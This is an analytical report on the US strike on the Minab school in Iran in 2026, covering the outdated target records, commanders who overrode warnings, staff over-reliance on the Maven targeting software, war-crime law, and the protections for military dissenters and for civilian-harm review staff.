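President Trump at first blamed Iran. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and that only the United States was known to have such missiles in this war. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The military had still not officially accepted this by late September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

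### Counting the dead

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | at least 175 | not given |
| UN and Iranian officials | at least 168 | more than 100 under the age of 12 |
| NPR | at least 165 | "many" |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
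| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

These counts may overlap. State media reported 168 children killed, while Military Times gives 168 as the minimum for all the dead, so someone may have confused the number of children with the total. The news outlet SAN attributes the figure of 156 to Amnesty, but a Bulgarian article, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, attributes it to local prosecutors. Amnesty may have repeated the prosecutors' count.

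Human Rights Watch could not verify the total because Iran had restricted communications and the group's researchers could not safely speak to witnesses. The group did match some names on published lists to body bags and caskets (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026).

### What officials have told reporters

The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March but has not published the result. Michigan Public (2026) said the inquiry would include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. Most of the inside information comes from two groups of anonymous officials. People involved in the inquiry spoke to Bloomberg, whose account ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, and three people familiar with the targeting decisions spoke to CNN.

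Outsiders can check the satellite images and the school's website, but not what these officials say about an analyst's note, overridden warnings, reliance on Maven or the absence of a civilian-harm review. Officials may also have reasons to stress other people's part in a failure with many causes.

According to a July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026), the inquiry's report reached Central Command in April and stayed there. Analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week of the strike. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the intelligence on a strike. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry replaced this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have done, and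 that Central Command had "locked down" the information from the interviews. Commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

### An entry ten years out of date

The United States keeps its records of foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database, which an AI-based platform called MARS is due to replace. The school building was still listed as an IRGC facility.

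Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An image from December 2025, two months before the attack, shows dozens of people who seem to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting.

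According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had relied on seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling because images that old would date from about 2019, when commercial pictures already showed the play markings. The military's image may have been less clear, or somebody may have looked at the school without recognising it as one.

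Seven years is about 28 times the 90-day limit in the 2015 instruction on estimating civilian harm, though it isn't certain that anyone broke a current rule.

Like the clinic recorded as a storehouse, the school could pass several checks because of one wrong entry. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, Orenstein (2026) points out that a lawyer who relied on the outdated entry would not have discovered the error, and calls the failure systemic rather than individual. Orenstein does not blame only the DIA, which supplied the data, because Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander all shared the duty to verify the target.

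### A note in the wrong system

At least one analyst had noticed the changes. Bloomberg reported that the analyst logged remarks about them in 2019, in a system not connected to the main database. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the finding never reached the people who made the decisions. A 24 July letter to Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), cites the analyst's concern.

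No public account gives the wording of the note. A later reader might have dismissed a note that mentioned only a new wall, but one saying that the building was now a school would have been hard to ignore.

The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had three days to raise those doubts by telephone. The Minab analyst had years, but when writing the note presumably had no strike to object to and nobody in particular to send it to. Reviewers given more time in February 2026 would have found the note only if they had searched the second system. Linking the two systems would have made that search almost effortless, and software does that sort of job well.

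### Warnings on old records

CNN's sources described a more direct warning in the system staff used to develop targets, which carried messages that some records were years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve any such target before it could join the strike list, and senior commanders approved many of them, including the site in Minab. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment, citing the inquiry.

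The requirement for a senior officer's approval was meant to add friction. It put the problem before someone who could stop the strike, but evidently didn't require that person to find out anything new before approving it.

In the commanders' defence, the warnings concerned the age of the records, and many records were old. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 targets carried such a warning and that 4 of the 400 were wrong. An officer who approved all 400 would be right 99% of the time, and each approval would seem safe. But 20 people could recheck all 400 in ten hours, at half an hour per record. If 3,000 records needed rechecking, they would need more than six 12-hour days. The real number is not public, so an outsider can't tell whether the commanders saved themselves a day or several weeks.

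Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes the law professor Adil Haque, who called the decision to proceed "inexcusable" because the intelligence on many targets was more than a decade old. His judgement is easier to accept for strikes on fixed sites, which could have waited, than for strikes on missile launchers.

### A list finished in a hurry

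In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, and officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalize the targets. Senior Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed the military to provide targets, according to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*.

Analysts could not update every record before the bombing started, so they began with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. They mostly finished these but left many fixed sites unchecked. The order made military sense because a launcher's recorded position can be wrong within an hour. However, it meant that buildings were checked least, and a building's use can change over ten years while its coordinates stay the same.

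Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high-priority target. That is a reason to hit the base on the first day, but a weak reason to include every building. If Prospect's count is right, planners could have set aside the one doubtful building and still hit the other 12 in the first wave.

In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the inquiry said that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The work includes assessing how each target serves the aims of the operation, so Maven may have cut some of the time people once spent thinking.

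The entry had been wrong for about ten years, so haste can explain only why nobody corrected it in the final days.

### Staff who expected an alarm

Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. It isn't clear why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

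Treating the absence of a software warning as reassurance is the form of automation bias that the aircraft experiments could not measure. Somebody could easily have tested whether that reassurance was justified by entering a practice target with a known error and seeing whether Maven flagged it.

The expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the records already carried warnings. The two groups of staff may have been looking at different screens. If a senior officer's approval moved the school onto the strike list without its warning, staff later in the process would have seen an ordinary target and assumed the record was up to date. No public account confirms this. If it did happen, a simple remedy would have been to display the record's age and the approving officer's name beside the target.

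### A team that nobody consulted

Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Officials said this was because cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one and because planners had decided not to involve it. These reviews were optional but had become routine in recent years.

The team was probably the most likely source of independent information. Its members map the civilians around a site, which can lead them to sources that targeting staff don't use. They might have found the school's website, or the Iranian business listings where Albergotti reports that Reuters found the school. But Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site.

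At half an hour per target, ten people working 12-hour days could review 1,000 targets in just over four days, while one person would need about six weeks. The remaining member could have reviewed about 100 targets in four days, so a random selection would have had a one-in-ten chance of including the school. Starting with old records of buildings in towns would have improved the odds.

Bloomberg counts two missiles, but Orenstein describes three, and writes that after the first the school phoned parents to say that children had survived and were sheltering inside. If that is right, an observer might have had one more chance to stop the later missiles. It isn't known whether anyone was watching, or whether Central Command had programmed all the missiles in advance.

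### Was the software at fault?

Former officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame because analysts had missed gradual changes in the images and overlooked public information about the school. A reviewer who saw a recent image without an older one beside it would have had little reason to doubt the label. Software could have compared the two pixel by pixel and detected the new wall and entrance. On this view, the military used too little AI.

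Later reporting partly supports this. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that Maven's new function for rechecking intelligence had already caught some anomalies. But when Albergotti wrote, Bloomberg had not yet reported that a human analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. Running two unconnected systems was therefore at least as much a part of the human error at Minab as misreading pictures. Better image analysis would not have helped if its results had also gone into the wrong system.

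Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. This is a reasonable defence, because staff working from a paper list with the same false entry could have chosen the same building. The new function shows that Palantir was able to build such a check, but not that anyone had asked for it before the strike.

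Still, software can make an old error more convincing. The site was among the potential targets entered into Maven, and among those Maven recommended for the first day. Orenstein suggests that AI may have "laundered" the outdated classification by making it falsely appear to rest on confident analysis. That remains a hypothesis, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's role in the strike as unclear.

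Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* quotes an internal report that denied the technology was responsible and blamed a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". The article objects to separating human error from the technology, because AI tools shape how people process intelligence. It argues that an army that uses such a tool must verify that the tool is accurate and reliable. By that standard, even if Palantir is right about its contract, Central Command could still have broken the law by trusting Maven to do something it didn't do.

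### Whether the strike was a crime

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had broken its duty to take every feasible step to check what the building was. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another American attack on the same day were war crimes. Human Rights Watch also found a violation and refused to call the strike a blameless mistake.

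The target was easier to verify than most because it was a fixed site, the evidence was public, and the United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war. Planners who pick the date of an attack have more control over how much time there is to check than a commander who meets an unexpected threat, although they may lose surprise or an opportunity by waiting.

Orenstein agrees that the strike appears to have broken the law but doubts, on the facts known in March, that it was a war crime. American practice allows for a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. A sincere but negligent belief would not make the strike lawful, though it could reduce an individual's guilt. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence would not be enough. The United States is not a party to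 that treaty.

The disagreement is largely about recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Human Rights Watch counts reckless violations as war crimes, while Orenstein reads the Rome Statute as requiring more. Two lawyers could therefore agree on every fact about the Minab strike and still disagree about whether it was a war crime.

Orenstein thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for the misclassification unless someone had specifically warned them of it. CNN has since reported that the commanders knew the records were old, but there is no evidence that they knew this one described a school.

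Orenstein considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because it doesn't require intent to hit a civilian building. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Orenstein had in mind whoever failed to update the data. If CNN's sources are right, the officer who approved the flagged record might be another candidate. Prospect cites a Reuters report that the inquiry had become a formal "15-6" investigation, which can lead to disciplinary action. But an official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers, which would make it harder to hold any one person responsible.

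Iran may also have broken the law. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, points out that a defender must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and that the inquiry may find Iran failed to do so by having a school next to a base. Amnesty also called on Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Even if Iran did break the law, the United States still had a duty to verify the target.

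Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after civilians die. Lawyers were still examining the strike in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) assessed the evidence of a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. The next day, they examined American accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

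### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's September report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public information that could reveal a school's website, for example, and has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

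These changes address the out-of-date entry and the missing alarm. They would probably have given the school a better chance, since its walls, markings and website could have been found. But no detection rates are public, and a report that the software has caught "some anomalies" doesn't show how many it missed.

Pentagon officials say Maven can't remove a target or correct the military's main databases. This leaves a gap much like the one in 2019. If Maven flags a school and an analyst takes it off one strike list, the old entry will stay in the database until somebody corrects it, and staff who later use the database without Maven could nominate the school again. The gap would close if whoever resolves a flag had to correct the original record or send the correction to someone who can.

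A commander can also still override the new warning flags. The published summary mentions stronger review procedures but not whether an officer must look at a recent image or give a reason before approving a flagged target. Without such a requirement, a rush like the one in February could make the new alerts as ineffective as the old ones. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that wrong intelligence will lead to more deadly errors.

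### Whether more review would have saved the school

According to the officials, the one specific doubt about the site never reached anyone who could stop the strike. Senior commanders did hear a general doubt about old records, but they approved the targets anyway. The case supports linking analysts' notes to the target list and requiring someone to investigate a warning before the target is approved. It is weaker support for adding reviewers, because more people reading the same entry could all have approved it.

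Nobody can show that a better review would have caught the error. The evidence seems obvious to anyone who already knows that the building was a school. A tired analyst who saw dozens of figures in a yard beside a naval base, labelled "IRGC", might have taken them for recruits. The 2019 analyst did notice the changes, but an analyst with 14 minutes per target might not have. The check most likely to have worked is a quick look at a source outside the military's records. It would have taken minutes, the target was fixed, and the school was easy to find online.

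If the school was the only misidentified site among the first 1,000 targets, the list was 99.9% accurate, the same figure that Hamre gave Congress after the embassy bombing in Belgrade, but the one error still killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon has not said how many other records with warnings turned out to be wrong, or how many sites its staff removed in time. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Minab was the only failure or the one that became public because the building was full of children.

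## Who can object inside the chain of command, and at what cost

The analyst who logged changes at the Minab school in 2019 raised a doubt, which is the mildest form of dissent. Someone who believes a strike is wrongful can also advise the commander against it, refuse an order to carry it out, or report it afterwards in the hope of preventing another. US military law sets different conditions and levels of protection for each act.

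### Four ways to object

Anyone may raise a doubt. In *Reissuance and Implementation of DoD Directive 2311.01, DoD Law of War Program*, Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's top lawyer, tells service members to ask questions through appropriate channels and to consult the command's legal adviser. They don't need to suspect a crime, so an analyst can speak up just because a building looks wrong. Ney does not say who has to answer, or how soon.

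Lawyers and intelligence, weapons and civilian-harm staff can advise against a strike as part of their job. They can call it unlawful, or lawful but unwise, and the commander can overrule them. Maurer (2025), a former Army lawyer, argues in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from acting as a safeguard against misuse of the military.

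Ney writes that all service members must report potential violations of the law of war. A commander who has credible information about a possible violation must pass it on without first deciding whether one occurred. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) notes that federal law (Section 1034) protects lawful communications to Congress and inspectors general. The Pentagon also has procedures for investigating reprisals. But in 2024 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that US Africa Command was using outdated definitions of the incidents people had to report.

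| Act | Who may do it | How clear the illegality must be | What protects the objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a doubt | Anyone | No illegality needed | Official guidance, and the goodwill of superiors |
| Advising against a strike | Lawyers and other advisers | A professional opinion is enough | Custom, but superiors can overrule or replace the adviser |
| Refusing an order | Anyone who receives it | Obvious, if the person wants to be safe | A military judge who agrees that the order was unlawful |
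| Reporting afterwards | Everyone, as a duty | Credible information about a possible violation | Section 1034 and the rules against reprisals |

The most explicit protection covers reports, which are often made after people have died. An analyst with a vague worry about a building has a better chance of preventing a mistake but has to rely mostly on the goodwill of superiors.

### When a refusal is lawful

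Ney says service members must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. But Maurer (2026) writes in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the armed forces' criminal law, never defines an unlawful order and doesn't punish anyone simply for obeying one. A person who obeys may still be guilty of the crime the order required.

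Under the code, wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command can carry the death penalty in wartime. Courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. In other cases a military judge decides whether the order was lawful, and the subordinate's conscience does not excuse disobedience.

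People who obey have more protection than those who object. Under Rule 916(d), quoted by War on the Rocks, following orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. This defence failed for Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted over the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. The court found that even the most ignorant soldier would have known it was illegal to kill defenceless civilians.

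Suppose an officer thinks an order is 70% likely to be unlawful, but the law is obscure enough for experts to disagree. If the officer obeys, they will probably have a defence, because an ordinary person could not have known the order was unlawful. If they refuse and go to trial, there is a 30% chance that the order was lawful and that refusing it was a crime. Obeying is therefore safer, even though the officer thinks the order is probably illegal. The Orders Project (2025), which connects service members with experienced lawyers, describes the same problem.

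Maurer gives the example of a drone operator ordered to fire on a boat allegedly carrying drugs. The order comes through the chain of command and serves a military mission, and nothing in the courts-martial manual would mark it as patently unlawful. Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders and make it an offence to issue or obey one. The military-law expert Eugene Fidell argued in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be, given how varied military operations are.

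A clearer definition would do little to prevent mistaken targets. The order to attack the naval base at Minab would have looked lawful to anyone who trusted the file. A right to refuse helps an officer who already knows that an order is wrong, but the staff working on the Minab and Belgrade strikes first needed to find out that they had the wrong target.

Even repeating the rule in public has become risky. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders, and President Trump accused them of sedition. A year later, they said the administration's attacks had not stopped (Bublé, 2026, *Slotkin Says Trump Attacks Persist A Year After Military Video*).

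### The lawyers Hegseth dismissed

In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer, whom some accounts count as a third dismissal, had retired a few weeks earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*

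Hegseth said he fired the lawyers because they were not "well-suited" to the job, according to Firstpost's *US Defence Secretary fires top military lawyers, says not ‘well-suited’ for duty* (2025). *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) reports that he also said he did not want them to pose "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", but did not identify any such orders. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Berger's office had been asking about the legal basis for mass dismissals. A social media account had accused Berger of defying Hegseth's policy on diversity programmes, but the Army denied this.

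These lawyers set legal priorities for a whole service and advise its leaders. They do not sit in strike cells, so their removal took nobody out of a targeting review. But a captain serving as a military lawyer in a strike cell may conclude from it that telling a commander "no" can end a career. Nobody has measured whether lawyers now object less often.

Hegseth has since offered a more practical argument. TAG24 reports in *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices* that he ordered the review in March 2026 because he thought duplication kept lawyers from advising commanders where "seconds and minutes count". Moving lawyers closer to operations could strengthen the review of strikes. But Ioanes (2026) reports in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* that the military had also used roughly 600 of its lawyers as immigration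 judges and federal prosecutors. Those assignments leave fewer lawyers to advise commanders.

Hegseth set up a panel in May to review the whole military legal system. Steven Lepper, a retired general and military lawyer, says in Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) that Hegseth has shown no evidence that lawyers slow battlefield decisions.

Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced his retirement in July, nearly a year early, and cited personal reasons, according to *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026). Even departures that are not punishments may lead junior lawyers to conclude that raising objections is risky, if their seniors keep leaving. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues,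 2026) argues that candid advice depends on leaders being able to raise legal concerns without fear of retaliation.

### Objections to the boat strikes

In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it accused of smuggling drugs, and later extended the attacks to the eastern Pacific. The senior lawyer at US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, had said in August that the planned strikes were unlawful, but more senior officials, including some at the Justice Department, overruled him. Six sources gave this account to NBC News, whose report appears in Digitpatrox's *Top military lawyer raised legal concerns about boat strikes*. The Independent names the lawyer as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher and says such operations usually follow the command lawyer's opinion. According to Common Dreams, Meagher worried that service members could face legal consequences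 for taking part.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, "categorically" denied that any Pentagon lawyer with knowledge of the operations had raised concerns with lawyers in the chain of command about "the strikes conducted thus far". Read literally, the denial may not contradict NBC's account, because an objection made in August concerned strikes that had not yet happened. The denial is harder to reconcile with a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by The Daily Beast, that military lawyers and career officials had expressed concern to Pentagon leaders in spoken and written opinions.

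The government argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US operations involving strikes on alleged drug boats* (Schiciano, 2026) reports that the Justice Department concluded in a classified opinion that the president may authorise deadly force against them. According to Maurer, most outside experts disagree. Former government lawyers writing in Just Security say two safeguards have collapsed: the independence of Pentagon lawyers and leaders' deference to their advice.

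Meagher seems to have done what an adviser is supposed to do, by objecting early and to people with the power to act. Higher officials are entitled to disagree. The episode would be more troubling if they had decided on the strikes first and then looked for a lawyer to approve them, but there is no public record of how they reached their decision.

Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command, also clashed with Hegseth over the operations and announced his retirement within weeks, one year into the job. Schiciano's sources said Hegseth thought Holsey was not moving quickly or aggressively enough.

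The first attack, on 2 September, killed nine people and left two clinging to the wreckage, and a second strike killed them. Admiral Frank Bradley had asked the top lawyer at Joint Special Operations Command for advice before ordering the second strike, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). The White House said that strike was lawful and was carried out "in self-defense" to ensure the boat's destruction, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026). Legal experts told PBS News in *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) that attacking survivors would be a crime.

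In a well-known precedent, a British court tried the German submarine captain Heinz-Wilhelm Eck and members of his crew in 1945 for firing at survivors of a ship they had sunk. The Wire quotes the court's legal adviser as saying that the illegality of such an order must have been obvious "to the most rudimentary intelligence". Maurer also thinks this is one of the rare orders that nobody should obey. The second strike still went ahead, so even a legal rule that looks clear may not lead people in an operations room to refuse an order when a lawyer has been consulted. In Huber's *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?*, a retired colonel argues that a lawyer's reassurance does not remove the duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order.

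The Pentagon's inspector general is now examining whether Southern Command followed the six-phase targeting cycle, but not whether the strikes were legal. The strikes have continued, and one on 30 November 2026 killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

The dismissals and the boat strikes are evidence about how the US chain of command treats dissent, not about AI, since an army that kept its target lists on paper could treat objectors the same way.

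### Leaving the service

Some service members with moral objections try to leave the military. The Center on Conscience and War, which helps them apply for conscientious objector status, usually has about 50 clients a year. It helped about 140 from the start of the Iran war in February to August, according to The New Republic's *Conscientious Objectors Trying to Flee Military Skyrocket Under Trump*. Mann-Shafir reports in *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis* that most of them named the Minab school strike as the turning point.

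These numbers are tiny for a force of more than a million, and they come from organisations that support objectors. An objector's departure also doesn't correct errors in a target file. If the people most troubled by civilian deaths leave, those who remain may agree with each other more readily.

### Red teams and Israel's devil's advocates

An organisation can also make dissent somebody's job. A military red team challenges its own side's plans, for example by playing the enemy or looking for untested assumptions. After the Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general wanted strike cells to include people with a similar role. Someone assigned to criticise needs less courage than someone who volunteers, because colleagues expect the criticism.

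Israel has one of the oldest such units. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, although its intelligence service had seen signs of an attack. Military intelligence set up a control department in 1974, on an inquiry's recommendation, to check and contradict other branches' assessments, according to Al Majalla. People call it the devil's advocate unit, or *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true.

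The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in the three weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, and wrote twice to all the senior military and political decision-makers, according to Channel 12 reporting in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

According to Lawfare, a noncommissioned officer also wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids, and border observers reported attempts to disable cameras. A study by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, quotes an email in which a signals intelligence sergeant wrote that the plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered such warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." *The October 7 Attack* (Wyss, 2024) shows that some early claims later proved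 false, including the claim that Israeli intelligence had received no warning at all.

According to The Cipher Brief, the warnings failed because senior officials treated a belief about Hamas as beyond question. It also reports that the devil's advocate unit had shrunk to a handful of people. The unit had access to every decision-maker but could not make any of them act.

The unit's role as devil's advocate may have made its warnings easier to dismiss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a unit writes ten contrary papers a year and the prevailing view proves badly wrong once in ten years. Only one paper in 100 would be right about a disaster, and a busy general might reasonably stop reading them closely. Four warnings in three weeks suggest that the unit's head meant them. But readers who expect a devil's advocate to disagree can't easily tell a genuine warning from a routine one. Nemeth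 found this weakness in assigned dissent.

Officers also explained evidence away one piece at a time. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the Israeli military's inquiry found officers had attributed signs of Hamas activity on the night before the attack to the group's general concerns. If each of the five signs had an 80% chance of being innocent, an officer judging them separately might dismiss them all, but if the signs were independent, the chance that all five were innocent would be only 33% (0.8⁵).

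These warnings look clearer in hindsight, and nobody publishes the false alarms. Acting on a warning would also have meant moving troops, perhaps for weeks, whereas postponing a strike on a fixed building is much less disruptive. A red team in a targeting staff could therefore have more power than the Israeli unit had, such as authority to impose the one-day delay that the Belgrade case suggests.

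### Arguing with a ranked list

An objector who works alone at a screen with targeting software has fewer colleagues to ask. If each colleague independently has a 10% chance of sharing a doubt, an analyst who can ask ten people has a 65% chance of finding at least one ally (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while an analyst who can ask two has a 19% chance. An ally may bring another fact and can make speaking up less frightening.

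It is also harder to challenge a ranking than a person's judgement. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target could at least phone someone responsible for it. If software had nominated the building, whoever answered might have known no more than the caller. The officer would have had to object that the target looked wrong despite its high score, without knowing which facts had produced that score.

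Maurer suspects, from experience, that people are less likely to question an order when it comes from someone of much higher rank, when the task is routine and when they trust the person giving it. A targeting system could strengthen the last two influences, because the 300th recommendation of the day feels routine and staff who have seen 299 reasonable ones will tend to trust it.

People also need time to put unease into words. The officer who phoned Naples did not find support for the doubt until that evening. At 72 seconds per target, an analyst may notice something odd about a courtyard but have to approve or reject the target before working out what it is. Requiring objectors to prove their doubts would then favour the strike, reversing the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I.

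Software could help objectors by keeping a better record. People still disagree about what the Belgrade officer said in the last phone call, and a written message attached to the target's file would have settled it. Shulkitas proposes something similar, which he calls "deliberative friction", for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. The officer would send the commander a written objection and copy in an inspector general, while the commander kept control of the decision. This would suit doubts about targets too, because an inspector could recognise a problem across many files when one analyst may see only part of it.

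A record of objections would also show a hostile superior which analysts object most often. If commanders use it to decide promotions, analysts will soon stop writing anything down. Keeping a copy outside the commander's control protects the objection from deletion but does less to protect the analyst who made it.

### Debate before a decision, obedience after it

The strongest argument against encouraging dissent is that armed forces depend on obedience. A soldier who stops to argue during an attack can get other people killed. *U.S. v. Kisala* (2006) concerned a soldier who refused an anthrax vaccination. The highest US military court accepted that service members may challenge an order's lawfulness, but said a professional military could not function without a duty to obey lawful orders. Disagreeing with a commander's tactics does not justify refusing an order. Shulkitas adds that officers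 who refused every lawful policy they disliked would be putting their own judgement above the elected government's.

This is a good argument against making refusal easy, but it barely applies to raising doubts, giving advice or making reports, because all three leave the decision with the commander. An officer can argue against a strike, be overruled, and still carry it out if it is lawful.

Discipline and conscience may also support each other. Maurer describes a survey of more than 700 paratroopers in the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military were the most likely to favour obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but not orders that were definitely illegal. The survey measured stated beliefs, and some paratroopers might have acted differently under fire.

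The line between debate and obedience is less clear when a target is about to move, because the decision and the strike may be seconds apart. Most of the argument then has to take place earlier, as Santoro proposes. New facts can also arrive after the order. The officer who made the last-minute call to Naples was giving the commander new information, rather than reopening a lost argument. Officers should normally stop repeating an argument they have lost, but they have a duty to interrupt if they have just seen a child at the gate.

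## Staffing, rules and outside oversight that keep review in place

An officer who reports a child at the gate needs a colleague who can check the report and a rule that allows the strike to be delayed. Budgets and regulations, often settled years earlier, determine whether either exists. The US military began hiring people for this kind of work in 2022 and began letting them go in 2025.

### The civilian-harm system

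According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2025), the Pentagon's system for civilian harm mitigation grew out of a review that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered during the first Trump administration, which examined civilian casualties in the campaign against the Islamic State. In August 2022 the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a final deadline of September 2025. Congress then passed a law requiring the defence secretary to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

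The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined how much of the plan had been carried out. By February 2025 most of the military's major commands had posts for civilian-harm officers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had taken on the analysis of civilian life around possible targets. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, and Joint Special Operations Command had added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. A shared database of civilian-harm incidents was due to open in October 2025. The centre provided expertise to commands so that each did not have to maintain its own. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre had 40 civilian staff and had trained 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere.

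In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed options for abolishing the centre or shrinking it drastically. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Pete Hegseth had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but officials had already started making cuts. One command had cut most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. The Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and the committee in charge of the plan stopped meeting. The inspectors give no total for the jobs lost, but Central Command went from ten such jobs to one.

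The inspectors concluded that the military had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. Besides the cuts, delays and hiring problems contributed: the committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each action, and at least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. Staff reported their own progress through a tracking tool, and a Pentagon official called its data incomplete and inaccurate. Officials refused to let the inspectors use the tool or watch a committee meeting.

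The centre's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security describes doubts about the independence of the inspector general's office, because the previous inspector general lost the job suddenly and the successor had ties to the Trump administration. But the findings were unwelcome to the Pentagon, so any political pressure is more likely to have softened the criticism than invented it.

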